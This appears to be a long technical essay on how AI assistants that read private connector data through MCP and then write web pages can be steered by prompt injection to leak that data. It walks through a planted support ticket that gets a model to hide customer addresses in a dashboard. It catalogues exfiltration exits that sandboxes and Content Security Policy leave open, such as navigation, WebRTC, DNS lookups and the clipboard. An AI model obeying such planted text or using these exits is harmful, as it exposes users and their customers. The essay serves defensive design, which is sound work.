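# Treating web pages written by a language model as hostile after it has read private data

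## How a model that has read private data can write a page that leaks it

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT at first answered only from their training and what the user typed. They can now also read from the user's accounts in other services through connectors, which are authorised links to a mailbox, a ticket system or a file store. Sometimes they can write to these accounts too. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which assistants call outside tools. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists "verified and community" MCP connectors in a single directory for its web, desktop and mobile products, so the software a connector links to may come from a large vendor or from a developer the user has never heard of.

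Connectors often return private data and text written by outsiders in the same response. *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, an audit by the security firm PromptArmor, categorizes what common connectors carry. A mail connector brings in contracts, credentials and legal correspondence, along with messages from anyone who knows the address. A file connector brings in board papers along with outside collaborators' comments. A ticket connector brings in customer escalations and internal estimates, along with text that customers typed into a support form.

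Assistants have also recently begun to produce generated pages. A generated page is HTML, with or without scripts, that a model writes and a browser shows, such as a dashboard or an annotated report. Anthropic calls its version an "artifact". In Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, Anthropic describes an artifact as a live, interactive page that the model builds from anything the session can reach, including data from connected tools, and the page can call connectors again each time someone opens it. The host application, which is the assistant's own web or desktop program, displays the page and holds the user's login. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* used a proxy between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and found that the server strictly checks the form of a publishing request but publishes the page without checking what it contains.

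Indirect prompt injection connects the two changes. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. One candidate hides text in his CV that tells the assistant to approve him. He has no access to the assistant and only has to write something that it will read.

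### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The host application assembles this sequence (the context) from the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and the connector's response. Tags in the sequence mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence.

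Older software separates instructions from data more firmly. David C compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries solved that problem by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no separate slot for data. The tags are more tokens in the same sequence, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary.

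Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly models have learned to rely on tags to tell who is speaking. They took ordinary web text that contained no instructions and wrapped identical passages in each of five tags: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. Next they took real messages that people had typed to chatbots and wrapped them in the tool tag, which a connector's response would also carry. Across four models, the classifier put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88% and that of "tool" never above 20%. It should have reported "tool" nearly every time if the tag governed how the models classed the text.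 The models seem to infer who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds.

Ye and colleagues found that the more an injected command registered as user text, the more often the model obeyed it. This is good evidence for a mechanism but weaker evidence about how often the newest commercial models obey injected commands, because they tested four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

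They also point out a drawback of training a model to recognise typical attacks. This helps against the attacks in the training set, but a model that resists by recognising suspicious requests, without reliably identifying who made them, has to become suspicious of the same requests from its own user. A support manager organising a product recall might reasonably ask for "every customer's address on the page", while the same request inside a customer's ticket would be an attempt to steal data. The model can distinguish the two requests only by their source, which it tracks badly.

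### A dashboard of support tickets

Suppose a support manager has connected her AI assistant to the company's ticket system. Outside customers file tickets through a web form, and each record holds the customer's name, e-mail address and postal address.

1. She asks for a dashboard of the open tickets, by product and by age.
2. The assistant calls the connector, which returns two hundred ticket records. The host application places them in the context, tagged as tool output.
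3. An outsider wrote one of those tickets. It contains a plausible complaint, and also a passage meant for whatever software later reads it, which asks for the customers' addresses to go into the page and describes where.
4. The model writes the page. The charts are correct. The page also contains two hundred customers' addresses, in a part that the browser never draws on the screen.
5. The host application displays the page, and the manager sees the dashboard she asked for.

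Nothing has leaked yet, because the manager is allowed to see those addresses and they have travelled only from her ticket system to her own screen. A leak needs an exit, which is any route by which data in the page can reach someone who should not have it. Exfiltration means delivering private data to an attacker through an exit. This page has at least three possible exits.

The quickest way for the page to leak data is through an automatic image request. An HTML page gives the web address of each picture, and a browser normally fetches the picture as soon as it draws the page. A web address can carry extra text after the server's name. If the model has put the customers' details there, the browser sends them with the request to the server, which can log them whether or not it returns a picture. The manager only has to open her dashboard for this to happen. A Content Security Policy, a set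 of rules sent with a page that tells the browser which addresses it may contact, can block such requests.

A link can leak data in the same way, but only if someone clicks it. The model puts the data in the link's address and can give the link any label that a person looking at a dashboard would plausibly click. Clicking opens a new page and loads nothing into the current one, so a rule against outside pictures won't necessarily block the leak.

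Sharing can leak the data without any request to the attacker's server. The manager likes the dashboard and sends it to a supplier, or opens it to anyone who has the link. Any recipient can then read the hidden data in the page's source. In a test by Pluto Security, an agent following a doctored integration guide wrote six made-up credentials into a script block that never appears on screen, then published the page. Artifacts start private to their author, so a person still had to share the page before anyone else could see it. On business plans, as Anthropic's *Share artifacts* warns, sharing an artifact that came from a chat also lets its viewers open the chat's files and attachments. A spreadsheet of exported tickets in the chat would therefore be exposed even if the dashboard itself contained no private data.

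Sharing the page is less likely to work for an attacker than an image request, because somebody has to pass the page on and the attacker has to be among those who receive it, as a customer waiting for a status report might well be. But sharing can still leak data when the network rules are perfect.

The ticket route is well documented. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, by Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes two demonstrations from the summer of 2025 that began with a support ticket, one against Atlassian's MCP server and one against the coding tool Cursor. Neither needed a generated page. In the Atlassian case the data came back to the attacker in the ticket, and in the Cursor case the assistant passed it to a website. PromptArmor gives a similar scenario, in which a customer's ticket gets the model to read a confidential internal article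 and post it back to the customer as a reply. An administrator can block those routes by making the ticket connector read-only and switching off web access, but a generated page can open new ones without the administrator knowing.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination that leaves a system open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. In the dashboard case these are the customers' addresses, the outsider's ticket, and the image, link or share. Without the outsider's text, nobody is directing the model. Without the addresses, there is nothing to steal, and without a way out, they stay on the manager's screen. In a later post, collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable way to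 prevent these attacks, and that the way out is generally the easiest to remove. For a ticket dashboard it is almost the only choice, because the model's job is to read customers' tickets alongside their records.

The idea grew out of a series of leaks dating back to 2023. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) tested indirect injection on a synthetic search application built on GPT-4. One of its experiments split the attack into two stages, with one instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and a second tied to a search query. Willison's list of affected products starts with ChatGPT in April 2023, includes Google Bard that November, and reaches fourteen entries by February 2025. One common method used rendered images. Chat windows render Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text and including pictures. The model wrote an image reference with private data in its address,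 and the chat window sent out that data when it fetched the image. In August 2024 researchers got a similar result from Slack's assistant with a link that the user had to click. According to Willison, the vendors promptly fixed almost all of these, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

That repair was manageable because few Markdown constructs can trigger a network request, and a vendor can filter them one at a time. A full page is harder to filter. Anthropic lets an artifact include anything that can be written in HTML, CSS and inline JavaScript. A script can assemble a web address after the page has loaded, wait until the viewer does something, or act on data that arrived long after the model finished writing.

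A full page also makes the third part of the trifecta, a way to send data out, harder to see. The page runs later in a browser, possibly on somebody else's computer, and unless something restricts the browser, it can make requests that the model had no means of making. Willison wrote about agents, and the natural way to check an agent is to go through its list of tools. That list doesn't include the browser, so an assistant with a read-only ticket connector and no web access appears to have only two of the three parts.

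People disagree about whether newer models have made this problem less pressing. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in Claude Code's automatic mode, and one of its engineers said the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation, and he described an attack through a malicious software package that he did not think the safeguard could stop. The result suggests that injection has become harder, but a designer cannot rely on it as a security boundary, because a real attacker can try something outside the 72 scenarios tested.

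### Who attacks, and what they control

The outsider with a ticket is one of four cases that a designer has to consider.

| Who attacks | What they control | What they gain | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who plants text | The wording of a ticket, message, file or web page that the model reads | Data from the user's connected accounts, sent out through the page | The user, and the people whose data the user holds |
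| A page author who targets viewers | The whole page, scripts included, and the invitation to open it | What viewers type into the page, and what it can fetch or do through their accounts | Whoever opens the page |
| A malicious connector server | Every response it returns, and the log of every query it receives | The queries themselves, and data from other connectors if its responses steer the model | The user, and the people whose data sits in the connected accounts |
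| Nobody: the model errs | Nothing | Nothing by design; a recipient gets the data by accident | The people whose data the page discloses |

Who wrote a shared page matters because the page can act for the person viewing it. When an artifact calls a connector, Anthropic asks the viewer's permission and then runs the call through the viewer's own account. A page may offer buttons that post a message or update an issue in the viewer's name. This protects the author's data from the viewer, but the viewer has to trust the page, and Anthropic advises people to treat someone else's artifact as they would a file from an unknown sender. The risk remains even if the author is honest. If a ticket steered the model while it wrote the manager's dashboard, everyone she shares the dashboard with is opening a page that an outsider partly wrote.

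A malicious connector server can plant text in its responses and can also receive private data through the model's queries. PromptArmor points out that even a "read-only" lookup sends the query to a third party, whose operator can read it in the server's logs. If the model looks up each customer's address through a mapping connector to add a map to the dashboard, the connector's operator gets the address list, even if the map never appears.

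Errors that involve no attacker are easy to overlook because they don't look like attacks. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on their security testing at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) consider both deliberate attackers and ordinary users who stumble on a failure. The ticket dashboard could very plausibly leak data through such an error. To let the manager sort and filter the table, the model copies the complete ticket records into the page's script but displays only three columns. This is a normal way to build a table, but when the manager shares the page, the recipients also get the columns that aren't displayed. A filter that looks for injected instructions wouldn't catch this leak because the page was built without any.

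### Two senses of "hostile"

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that one must assume a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output. They add that if the input includes private information, one must also assume the model will output private information.

For a generated page, this gives a rule with two parts. Once the model has read text that an outsider could have written, an attacker may have chosen every byte of the page. Once the model has read private data, every byte may also be secret. These are assumptions to design by. The great majority of pages will be neither malicious nor leaky, but nobody can pick out the exceptions by looking, because an attacker who chooses the bytes can also disguise the data. A scan for e-mail addresses would miss data hidden in the order of a table's rows, slight differences between shades of blue, or the digits in an image's filename.

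Either part can apply without the other. A page that the model built only from public websites falls under the first part, since it may be malicious but holds none of the user's secrets. If the model has read only the user's own notes, only the second part applies, and the danger is errors and careless sharing. Both parts apply to the ticket dashboard.

Web developers have long experience protecting a host application from a malicious page inside it, which might try to take the user's login, imitate the application's buttons or send commands in the user's name. They usually serve the page from a separate web address and show it in a sandboxed iframe, which is a page embedded in another with some of its browser powers removed. This protects the host application but not the customers' addresses, which are already in the page. If the page can still request one picture from a server of the attacker's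 choosing, it can send out the whole list of addresses.

David C commends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. By that rule, a page written after reading a stranger's ticket should have the privileges of a stranger's web page. The rule accounts for the stranger's influence on the page, but it is too permissive when the page also contains private data. A stranger's page on the open web can safely load pictures from anywhere and link to anywhere because it starts with no information about its visitor. The dashboard starts with two hundred addresses, so it needs tighter limits than an ordinary hostile website.

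A page can also leak data that the model never saw. If the page calls connectors when someone opens it, a script that an attacker may have chosen can read the viewer's records as they are fetched. The private data to protect therefore includes everything that such a page can fetch after it opens, as well as everything that was in the context when the model wrote it.

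## What browser rules can and cannot stop a page from sending

The restrictions a browser already places on every page are the obvious starting point for containing the ticket dashboard. Browser makers built most of them to stop a page from reading another site's data, but the danger with the dashboard is what it can send. The specifications define fairly precisely what a page can send, provided browsers behave as documented.

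### Origins mostly control reading

The oldest restriction is the same-origin rule. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. A script can read and change pages from its own origin, as well as the cookies and other data the browser stores for that origin, but it can do almost nothing to a page from a different origin.

When a notebook's output shares an origin with the application around it, the output can alter that application. nteract's developers, who make a program for running data-analysis notebooks, show this with a harmless style rule that turns everything olive. When a notebook's output contains this rule in JupyterLab, another notebook application, the menu bar and sidebar turn olive too. In nteract, each output sits in an isolated frame, and only that frame changes colour. A hostile script in JupyterLab's output could also click the application's buttons.

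Hosts therefore often serve pages written by other people from a separate domain. A contributor to *Best practices/recommendations on safe HTML exports*, a discussion on the Jupyter project's forum, recommends this and points to GitHub, which keeps users' content on a different domain from their logins. A different port isn't enough, because browsers share cookies between a host's ports. If all generated pages shared one domain, they could read each other's stored data, so a page that an outsider had influenced could read whatever the manager's dashboard had saved. Each page needs its own origin, such as a subdomain that no other page uses.

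The same-origin rule doesn't stop the dashboard's script from sending the customers' addresses to an attacker. It lets a script send requests to nearly any server and only limits what the script can read back. If the script contacts the attacker's server, the browser withholds the reply unless that server agrees to share it, but the attacker doesn't need the script to read the reply. For some kinds of request, the browser first asks the server's permission, but this preliminary request already gives the server the URL, including any data the page has put in it.

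### What the sandbox removes

If an iframe has an empty `sandbox` attribute, the browser runs no scripts in the frame, submits no forms, opens no new windows and gives the page a throwaway origin that matches no other page's. The developer can then hand powers back one keyword at a time. These are the main ones:

- `allow-scripts` lets scripts run.
- `allow-same-origin` gives the page back the origin of its web address, with the cookies and storage that belong to it.
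- `allow-forms` lets the page submit forms.
- `allow-popups` lets it open new windows and tabs, which stay sandboxed unless a further keyword frees them.
- `allow-top-navigation` lets it replace the whole tab, including the host application, with another page.

If a page comes from the host application's own origin and its sandbox has both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin`, its script can reach the frame element that holds it and remove the sandbox. Leaving out `allow-same-origin` avoids this and also separates generated pages from each other, since each gets its own new origin.

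The dashboard needs `allow-scripts` for the manager to sort and filter it. The sandbox doesn't restrict network requests, so it has no keyword for allowing them. A sandboxed page can load pictures from anywhere, and if its scripts run, they can contact servers directly.

This gap appeared in Notebook Intelligence. The project's *AI coding assistant for JupyterLab* describes it as a free, open-source assistant that can connect to MCP servers. Its chat panel displayed HTML from the model or from an MCP tool in a frame whose only permission was `allow-scripts`. In pull request 297 to the project, *security: inject strict CSP into HTMLFrame blob document*, pjdoland (2026) pointed out that such a frame cannot reach cookies or the surrounding page, but its scripts can still contact any address the user's browser can reach, including machines inside a company's network and the special address where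 cloud servers give out information about themselves. An outsider normally can't contact those machines, but could do so through the frame's scripts. The same-origin rule would still stop the scripts from reading most of the replies, except where the target shares them too freely.

The proposed repair, dated 18 May 2026 and still pending on 26 May, would insert a strict Content Security Policy into the HTML before the frame displays it. It is a small change to one component, and it suggests that a developer can easily choose the right sandbox setting and still leave the page with network access.

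### What a Content Security Policy adds

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a list of directives, each followed by the sources it permits. The current working draft is *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards.

Three of its directives matter most for the dashboard. `script-src` controls which scripts may run, whether they come from external files or are written in the page itself. `img-src` controls where images may load from. `connect-src` controls where scripts may send requests, including over WebSockets (two-way connections that stay open), and where a link may send a notification when someone clicks it. All three are fetch directives, and `default-src` sets the value for any fetch directive that a policy leaves out. W3C suggests starting with `default-src 'none'` and adding only what the page needs.

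Two other directives, `form-action` and `frame-ancestors`, do not inherit from `default-src`. `form-action` limits where the page may submit a form, so a page whose only directive is `default-src 'none'` can still submit a form to any server if its sandbox allows forms. `frame-ancestors` limits which sites may embed the page. This stops a hostile site from framing the dashboard and tricking the manager into clicking on it, but it doesn't limit what the dashboard sends.

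Omitting `default-src` is a mistake even if every other fetch directive is strict. A page can include hints that the browser should fetch something in advance. No directive specifically covers these hints, so the draft's algorithm allows them all if the policy lacks `default-src`. The algorithm also needs correction, because one step looks for the result "Allowed" from a check that returns "Matches" or "Does Not Match". Read literally, it would make the browser block hints even for permitted servers.

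W3C presents CSP as a second layer of defence for a site whose own code is trustworthy but where an attacker may have injected something. It tells developers to keep `'unsafe-inline'`, the keyword that permits scripts written in the page, out of their policies. This advice doesn't carry over to a generated page, because all of the page's code is suspect. The designer can let the page's own scripts run and use the policy to stop them from contacting anyone, but this makes CSP the main barrier against a leak rather than the second layer it was meant to be.

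### The missing rule for navigation

A frame can always navigate itself, which means replacing its own contents with another page. The new page's web address can carry the customers' details just as a picture's can. A script can do this as soon as the dashboard opens, without the manager clicking a link. The data would already have been sent by the time she noticed that her charts had vanished, and she might not notice at all if the attacker's server returned a page that looked much the same.

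The CSP draft once included a directive, `navigate-to`, that would have limited where a page could send its viewer through links, forms and scripts. Mozilla built it into Firefox behind a preference because the specification wasn't final, and a developer started on a version for WebKit (2022), the engine in Safari. In October of that year, another WebKit developer noted that the directive had been removed from the draft a few weeks earlier. The only other browser he listed as having an implementation was Chrome, where it was also behind a flag, and Chrome's developers wanted it removed too. According to CentralCSP's *navigate-to*, the working group never settled how the directive should treat redirects and navigation to other origins. No browser shipped it to ordinary users, and it has no replacement. In the August 2026 draft, `form-action` is the only directive that checks a destination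 before the browser navigates there, and it applies only to forms.

The page that embeds the dashboard can probably close most of this gap. Its `frame-src` directive restricts what may load into the frames it contains. If it permits only the server that holds generated pages, the dashboard shouldn't be able to move its frame to the attacker's server. A developer's notes on running untrusted scripts, *container frame*, describe putting one frame inside another so that a script can't escape its policy by navigating, but they also call the design "not guaranteed to work". Some caution is warranted because the W3C standard has the browser check each request against the policies attached to it, while the separate HTML standard determines which page's policies those are when a frame moves itself. A designer who relies on `frame-src` here should test it in every browser the product supports.

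W3C's *Content Security Policy: Embedded Enforcement* lets a page require anything it loads in a frame to accept a given policy, and the browser blocks content that doesn't. This wouldn't prevent a leak by navigation, because the browser has to send the request before it can check whether the other server accepts the policy.

### Exits and the rules that cover them

The table applies to a frame whose only permission is `allow-scripts`. A message bridge is the channel an embedded page uses to send requests to the host application.

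| Exit | Sandbox | CSP | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests made by scripts | No effect | `connect-src` limits destinations | Any permitted destination |
| Script files from outside | No effect | `script-src` limits sources | Any permitted source |
| Images | No effect | `img-src` limits sources | Any permitted source |
| Forms | Blocks them | `form-action` limits destinations | Nothing, while either rule holds |
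| WebSocket | No effect | `connect-src` limits destinations | Any permitted destination |
| WebRTC | No effect | `webrtc 'block'` in the draft | Everything, if the browser lacks the directive |
| Links and navigation | Protects the rest of the tab, but lets the frame move itself | No directive in the page's own policy; the embedding page's `frame-src` may help | Data in the new web address |
| Pop-ups | Blocks them | No directive for a new window's address | Nothing, unless the host allows pop-ups |
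| DNS lookups | No effect | Stops lookups for blocked requests, but not a lookup alone | Small pieces of data in a host name |
| Copy and paste | No effect on ordinary copying | No effect | Whatever the viewer pastes elsewhere |
| Message bridge | No effect | No effect | Whatever the host application agrees to do |

WebRTC lets browsers exchange video, sound and data directly. It doesn't go through the ordinary request system, so `connect-src` doesn't cover it. The W3C defines a separate directive for it, which takes either `'allow'` or `'block'`, but a March 2025 copy of *container frame* listed that directive as unshipped. Browsers may have added it since. Browsers ignore directives they don't recognise, so including it in a policy is harmless but may have no effect.

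DNS, the domain name system, turns host names into numerical addresses. When a browser looks up a name, the query can reach whoever runs that domain's name server, so putting data in a host name can expose it to an attacker even if the browser never connects. CSP checks an ordinary request before it reaches the network, so a blocked picture causes no lookup. However, HTML also lets a page trigger a lookup alone, which CSP does not count as a request. A company can filter lookups on its own network, but this doesn't protect a manager working from home.

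A page can leak data through the clipboard, but only if the viewer copies something from it and pastes it elsewhere. When she copies a table, a script can add hidden columns to the clipboard along with the visible ones. If she then pastes the table into a reply to the customer who planted the text, he gets the hidden data even though the page sent nothing.

### A strict policy for the ticket dashboard

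Suppose the host application runs at `assistant.example` and serves each generated page from its own subdomain of `pages.example`. The server could send the dashboard with this policy (as a single line in practice):

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  sandbox allow-scripts;
  default-src 'none';
  script-src 'unsafe-inline';
  style-src 'unsafe-inline';
  img-src data:;
  form-action 'none';
  base-uri 'none';
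  frame-ancestors assistant.example;
  webrtc 'block'
```

The host application would put the page in an iframe with `sandbox="allow-scripts"`, and the host's own policy would include `frame-src *.pages.example`. The page's policy repeats the sandbox line because somebody could copy the dashboard's address and open it in a separate tab. There, no iframe restricts the page, and `frame-ancestors` doesn't apply because the page isn't embedded. The sandbox line in the page's policy still applies, but the host's `frame-src` doesn't, so the page can again navigate to any address.

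Inside the host application, this stops the automatic image request that was the quickest leak in the ticket example, because only images embedded in the page as data can load. `connect-src` falls back to `default-src 'none'`, so the dashboard's scripts can't contact a server or open a WebSocket. They also can't submit a form or load outside scripts, fonts or stylesheets, and the sandbox stops them from opening a window or replacing the tab. They can still draw and sort the charts, because `'unsafe-inline'` lets the code in the page run.

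Data can still leave through navigation in any browser that doesn't apply the host's `frame-src` as expected, through WebRTC in any browser without the directive, and through DNS lookups. The policy also can't stop people from sharing the page, such as a manager who sends a supplier the page with two hundred addresses in its source. If the dashboard can do without sorting and filtering, the designer can drop `allow-scripts` as well. This would close WebRTC and leave navigation dependent on a click, since a sandbox without scripts also blocks automatic page refreshes.

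Reports of blocked requests are useful, but they can create another copy of the data. A browser can report every policy violation to an endpoint named in the policy. It first removes any username, password and anything after a `#` from the blocked web address, but leaves the rest. If the dashboard tried to send out the customers' details in an image's address, those details would end up in the host's error log. W3C also warns developers to treat the reports as attacker-controlled data, which matters if someone later asks an assistant to summarise the log.

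### Putting the policy inside the page

Running a separate domain for generated pages is a burden for a small project. Willison looked for a way to avoid it while building his own version of Claude artifacts, which rely on a sandbox and CSP. A page can set its CSP in a `<meta>` tag, and an iframe can take its HTML from the `srcdoc` attribute instead of a web address. He worried that a hostile script would delete the tag.

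Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, reported that JavaScript cannot escape a policy set this way. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the policy stayed in force when scripts in a sandboxed frame tried to remove the tag, alter it and replace the whole document. It also stayed in force when the frame moved to a `data:` address, which contains the full text of the page.

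This result is consistent with the specification. The browser reads the policy once and ignores later changes to the tag. If a script adds a second policy, the browser enforces both, so the addition can only tighten the rules. A page that a script creates within the browser, such as a nested `srcdoc` frame, inherits a copy of its creator's policy. Because the tests agree with the specification, the result is fairly solid for those two browser engines. Willison doesn't report a test on Safari.

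W3C says that a `<meta>` policy doesn't cover content that comes before it, so the host has to put the tag ahead of everything the model wrote. Searching the generated HTML for its `<head>` and inserting the tag there would be risky, because an attacker could place an image earlier in the file. The `<meta>` form also doesn't support the `sandbox` and `frame-ancestors` directives, so the host has to put the sandbox on the iframe. If the host adds the tag only when it displays the page, a saved copy opened outside the iframe has no protection.

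Willison used the technique in a released product, *Datasette Apps* (Willison, 2026). Datasette is his tool for exploring and publishing databases, and the apps are single-file HTML pages that run inside it, often written by a model. The policy he prints starts with `default-src 'none'`, permits scripts and styles written in the page, and limits images to ones that need no outside server. It has no `form-action`, while his description of the shipped sandbox includes `allow-forms`. Under the specification, this combination would let an app submit a form to any server. The policy in the post may be abridged, and a script that can navigate its own frame gains little from a form, but the example shows how easy it is to assume wrongly that `default-src` also restricts forms.

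The policy also makes pages less useful. One of Willison's demonstrations is a searchable timeline of news, blog posts and software releases. A search for "usercontent" finds entries with pictures hosted on a GitHub domain, but the pictures don't load. A page under the same policy can't load a charting library from a public server, so the model has to write the charting code into the page. It also can't fetch fresh data unless the host provides a way.

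### Designing the message bridge

An embedded page usually communicates with its host through a message bridge. The browser function `postMessage` lets two pages exchange messages even if they have different origins. *Seamless Sandboxed Iframe Prototype* (Willison, 2026) shows the simplest case, in which the embedded page sends only its height so that the host can resize the frame. An attacker gains very little from this if the host checks that the height is a sensible number.

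The ticket dashboard would need to request more data, such as current ticket counts whenever the manager opens it. The host application then has to decide which requests to grant, and it should treat every one as if the attacker had written it.

The host first has to establish which page sent the message. The standard check looks at the sender's origin, which the browser attaches to each message. But the browser reports every sandboxed page's origin as "null", so this check can't distinguish the dashboard from another sandboxed frame. The host should also check that the sender is the particular frame it created.

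The host's replies can also reach an attacker. A host can't address a message to a throwaway origin, so it has to send the message to whatever page is in the frame. If the dashboard has asked for the ticket records and then moved its frame to the attacker's server, the attacker's page receives them. `MessageChannel` creates a private pair of ports, and the host gives one to the page. The channel closes when the page navigates away, so a page from outside can neither send commands nor collect replies. The host must hand over the port only once, because if it offers a new port every time the frame finishes loading, the attacker's page gets one too. Willison's first version used `postMessage` alone. *datasette-apps 0.1a1* (Willison, 2026) records the switch to `MessageChannel`, which he made after a language model warned him that the frame might load code from an untrusted domain. He didn't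 think the attack applied to his design but wanted the extra protection.

The messages should be narrow. A request type such as "fetch this web address for me" would undo the policy, because the host would send the data out for the page. The dashboard needs only one request, which takes no input from the page and returns open-ticket counts by product. Datasette Apps is more permissive, which suits a tool for exploring data. An app can write its own SQL queries, but the host runs them as read-only and only against approved databases. To change data, the app has to use a stored query that a user has written in advance and approved for that app. In Willison's example, the app supplies a to-do item's title, due date, priority and completion status, and the stored query fixes the rest of the command.

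The page should also hold no credentials. The host keeps the login, calls the ticket system and passes back only the result. If a script on the page had an access token, it could send the token out through any channel the browser rules leave open. The attacker could then query the ticket system until the token expired, even after the manager had closed the dashboard.

A bridge that can write gives the page a way to send data out. If the dashboard may post replies to tickets, a script can put the address list in a reply to the attacker's ticket, and the ticket system will deliver it. CSP doesn't block this, because the browser sends nothing to an unapproved server. The host can show the manager the reply's full text and recipient, and wait for her approval before posting it. The approval dialog has to be outside the frame, so that the page can't draw over it or press its buttons.

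A warning about links has the same limit. Datasette Apps shows a confirmation box when someone follows an external link from an app (Willison, 2026, *datasette-apps 0.1a2*). The host page can't see clicks inside a frame with a different origin, so some code in the frame has to report them. The warning helps with honest apps and ordinary links, but a hostile script in the same frame could navigate without reporting anything.

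### Who may add a destination

Users will eventually want a page to contact an outside server. In *CSP Allow-list Experiment*, Willison (2026) tried letting them approve access when a request is blocked. His tool replaces the page's `fetch` function with one that detects when CSP blocks a request and notifies the host. The host then shows the blocked origin and prompts the user to choose whether to add it to the allow-list. If the user agrees, the host rebuilds the policy and reloads the page.

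The page must reload because its policy can't be loosened once the browser has read it, and reloading may wipe out whatever the user was doing. A worse problem is that the user has too little information to decide whether to allow the request. In Willison's screenshot, the dialog shows only the origin of a nature-observation service, not what the page would send there. A manager whose dashboard asked to contact a plausible map service would have little basis for refusing. A hostile page could also trigger the prompt repeatedly. She could stop the prompts by ticking a box in the browser's dialog, but that could also block a request she wanted. Willison described this approach as an experiment and hadn't added it to Datasette Apps at the June launch.

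Approval can also cover more than the user intends. According to the package page for Datasette, an origin approved for network access in Datasette Apps can also supply images, scripts and stylesheets. If a user approves a server so that the page can read exchange rates, that server can also supply code, and the page can send it data through an image address. Approved destinations have also caused several real leaks, which are described in Willison's *12 posts tagged “content-security-policy”*.

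Willison originally let users of Datasette Apps choose the permitted destinations for apps they created, a flaw he had to fix for the launch version. A security review he requested from a language model, Claude Fable 5, found that a user with few privileges could create an app that read every available table and sent the contents to a server the user had approved. The user only had to persuade an administrator to open the app. The bridge would then run the app's queries with the administrator's access, exposing data the user had no right to see.

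Each part had worked as designed. The policy permitted only approved destinations and the bridge ran only read-only queries, but the person choosing the destination could put someone else's data at risk. Willison's fix requires a separate permission, meant for trusted staff, to set arbitrary destinations. An administrator can offer everyone else a fixed list to pick from. The drawback is that an author who needs a new data source has to ask for it. For the ticket dashboard, the equivalent would be to stop both the model and the manager's chat session from adding destinations, since an outsider's ticket may be influencing both the page and the assistant's explanation of why the page needs a new destination.

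## Limits set before the page is written

Browser rules limit where a finished page can send data, but they don't check whether the supplier who receives the dashboard should see the addresses in it. They also don't restrict what a model writes after reading an outsider's ticket. Other designs control the assistant itself by limiting what the model reads, which tools it may then call, and who may receive the result.

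### The audience rule

Information-flow control, whose theory dates from the 1970s, labels data by its source and blocks any output whose labels don't fit its destination. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents, programs that let a model call one tool after another until it finishes a task. Each item has a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which marks it as untrusted if an attacker could have tampered with it.

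Whatever the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context. Let R(s) be the set of people who may read a source s. If the model read sources s₁ to sₙ before writing a page, then

R(page) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ)

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the permitted audience is everyone who may read every source. The page may go to a destination only if everyone who can read it there belongs to that audience.

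Suppose the support manager, Ana, and her colleagues Ben and Caro can all read the tickets. Ana asks for a dashboard that marks the customers who have also written to her directly, so the assistant reads her mail as well, which only she may read. The intersection of {Ana, Ben, Caro} and {Ana} is {Ana}, so the host application may show the page only to her, even if her mail contributed just a few ticks in one column. An image request to an attacker's server and a reply to the attacker's ticket both fail the same test, because either would reach the attacker, who isn't in the set.

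The test depends only on where the data came from, so disguising the data in the page doesn't help an attacker. It counts every source in the model's context because nobody can reliably trace which parts the model used.

Integrity labels combine in the opposite direction. One untrusted ticket among two hundred makes the whole page untrusted. This matters for exceptions to the audience rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent send data if every recipient may read it, or if the decision to send it came from a context with no untrusted data. Ana can therefore tell her assistant to send a private note to somebody new, but not the dashboard, because outsiders' tickets were in the context when the model decided what to send.

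She could still press a "share" button in the host application, which would be her decision and not the model's. The host could use the labels to warn her first that the page draws on her mail and that Ben isn't entitled to read it.

### How labels accumulate

Reading another source can remove people from the audience but never add anyone. Suppose Ana's assistant reads the tickets, then a budget file that only Ana and Caro may open, then Ana's mail. The audience shrinks from three people to two and then to one. If Ana then asks for a dashboard of the tickets alone in the same conversation, still only she may open the page, because the model had the budget and the mail in its context when it wrote the page.

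Reading mail narrows a page's audience especially fast. Costa and colleagues took the readers of each message to be its sender and recipients. Once the assistant has read one message from a supplier to Ana and another from a lawyer to Ana, she is the only person who may read both. The set of permitted readers will rarely become empty, because the assistant reads through Ana's accounts and she may normally see everything it finds. In practice, strict labelling produces pages that their owner can view but not share.

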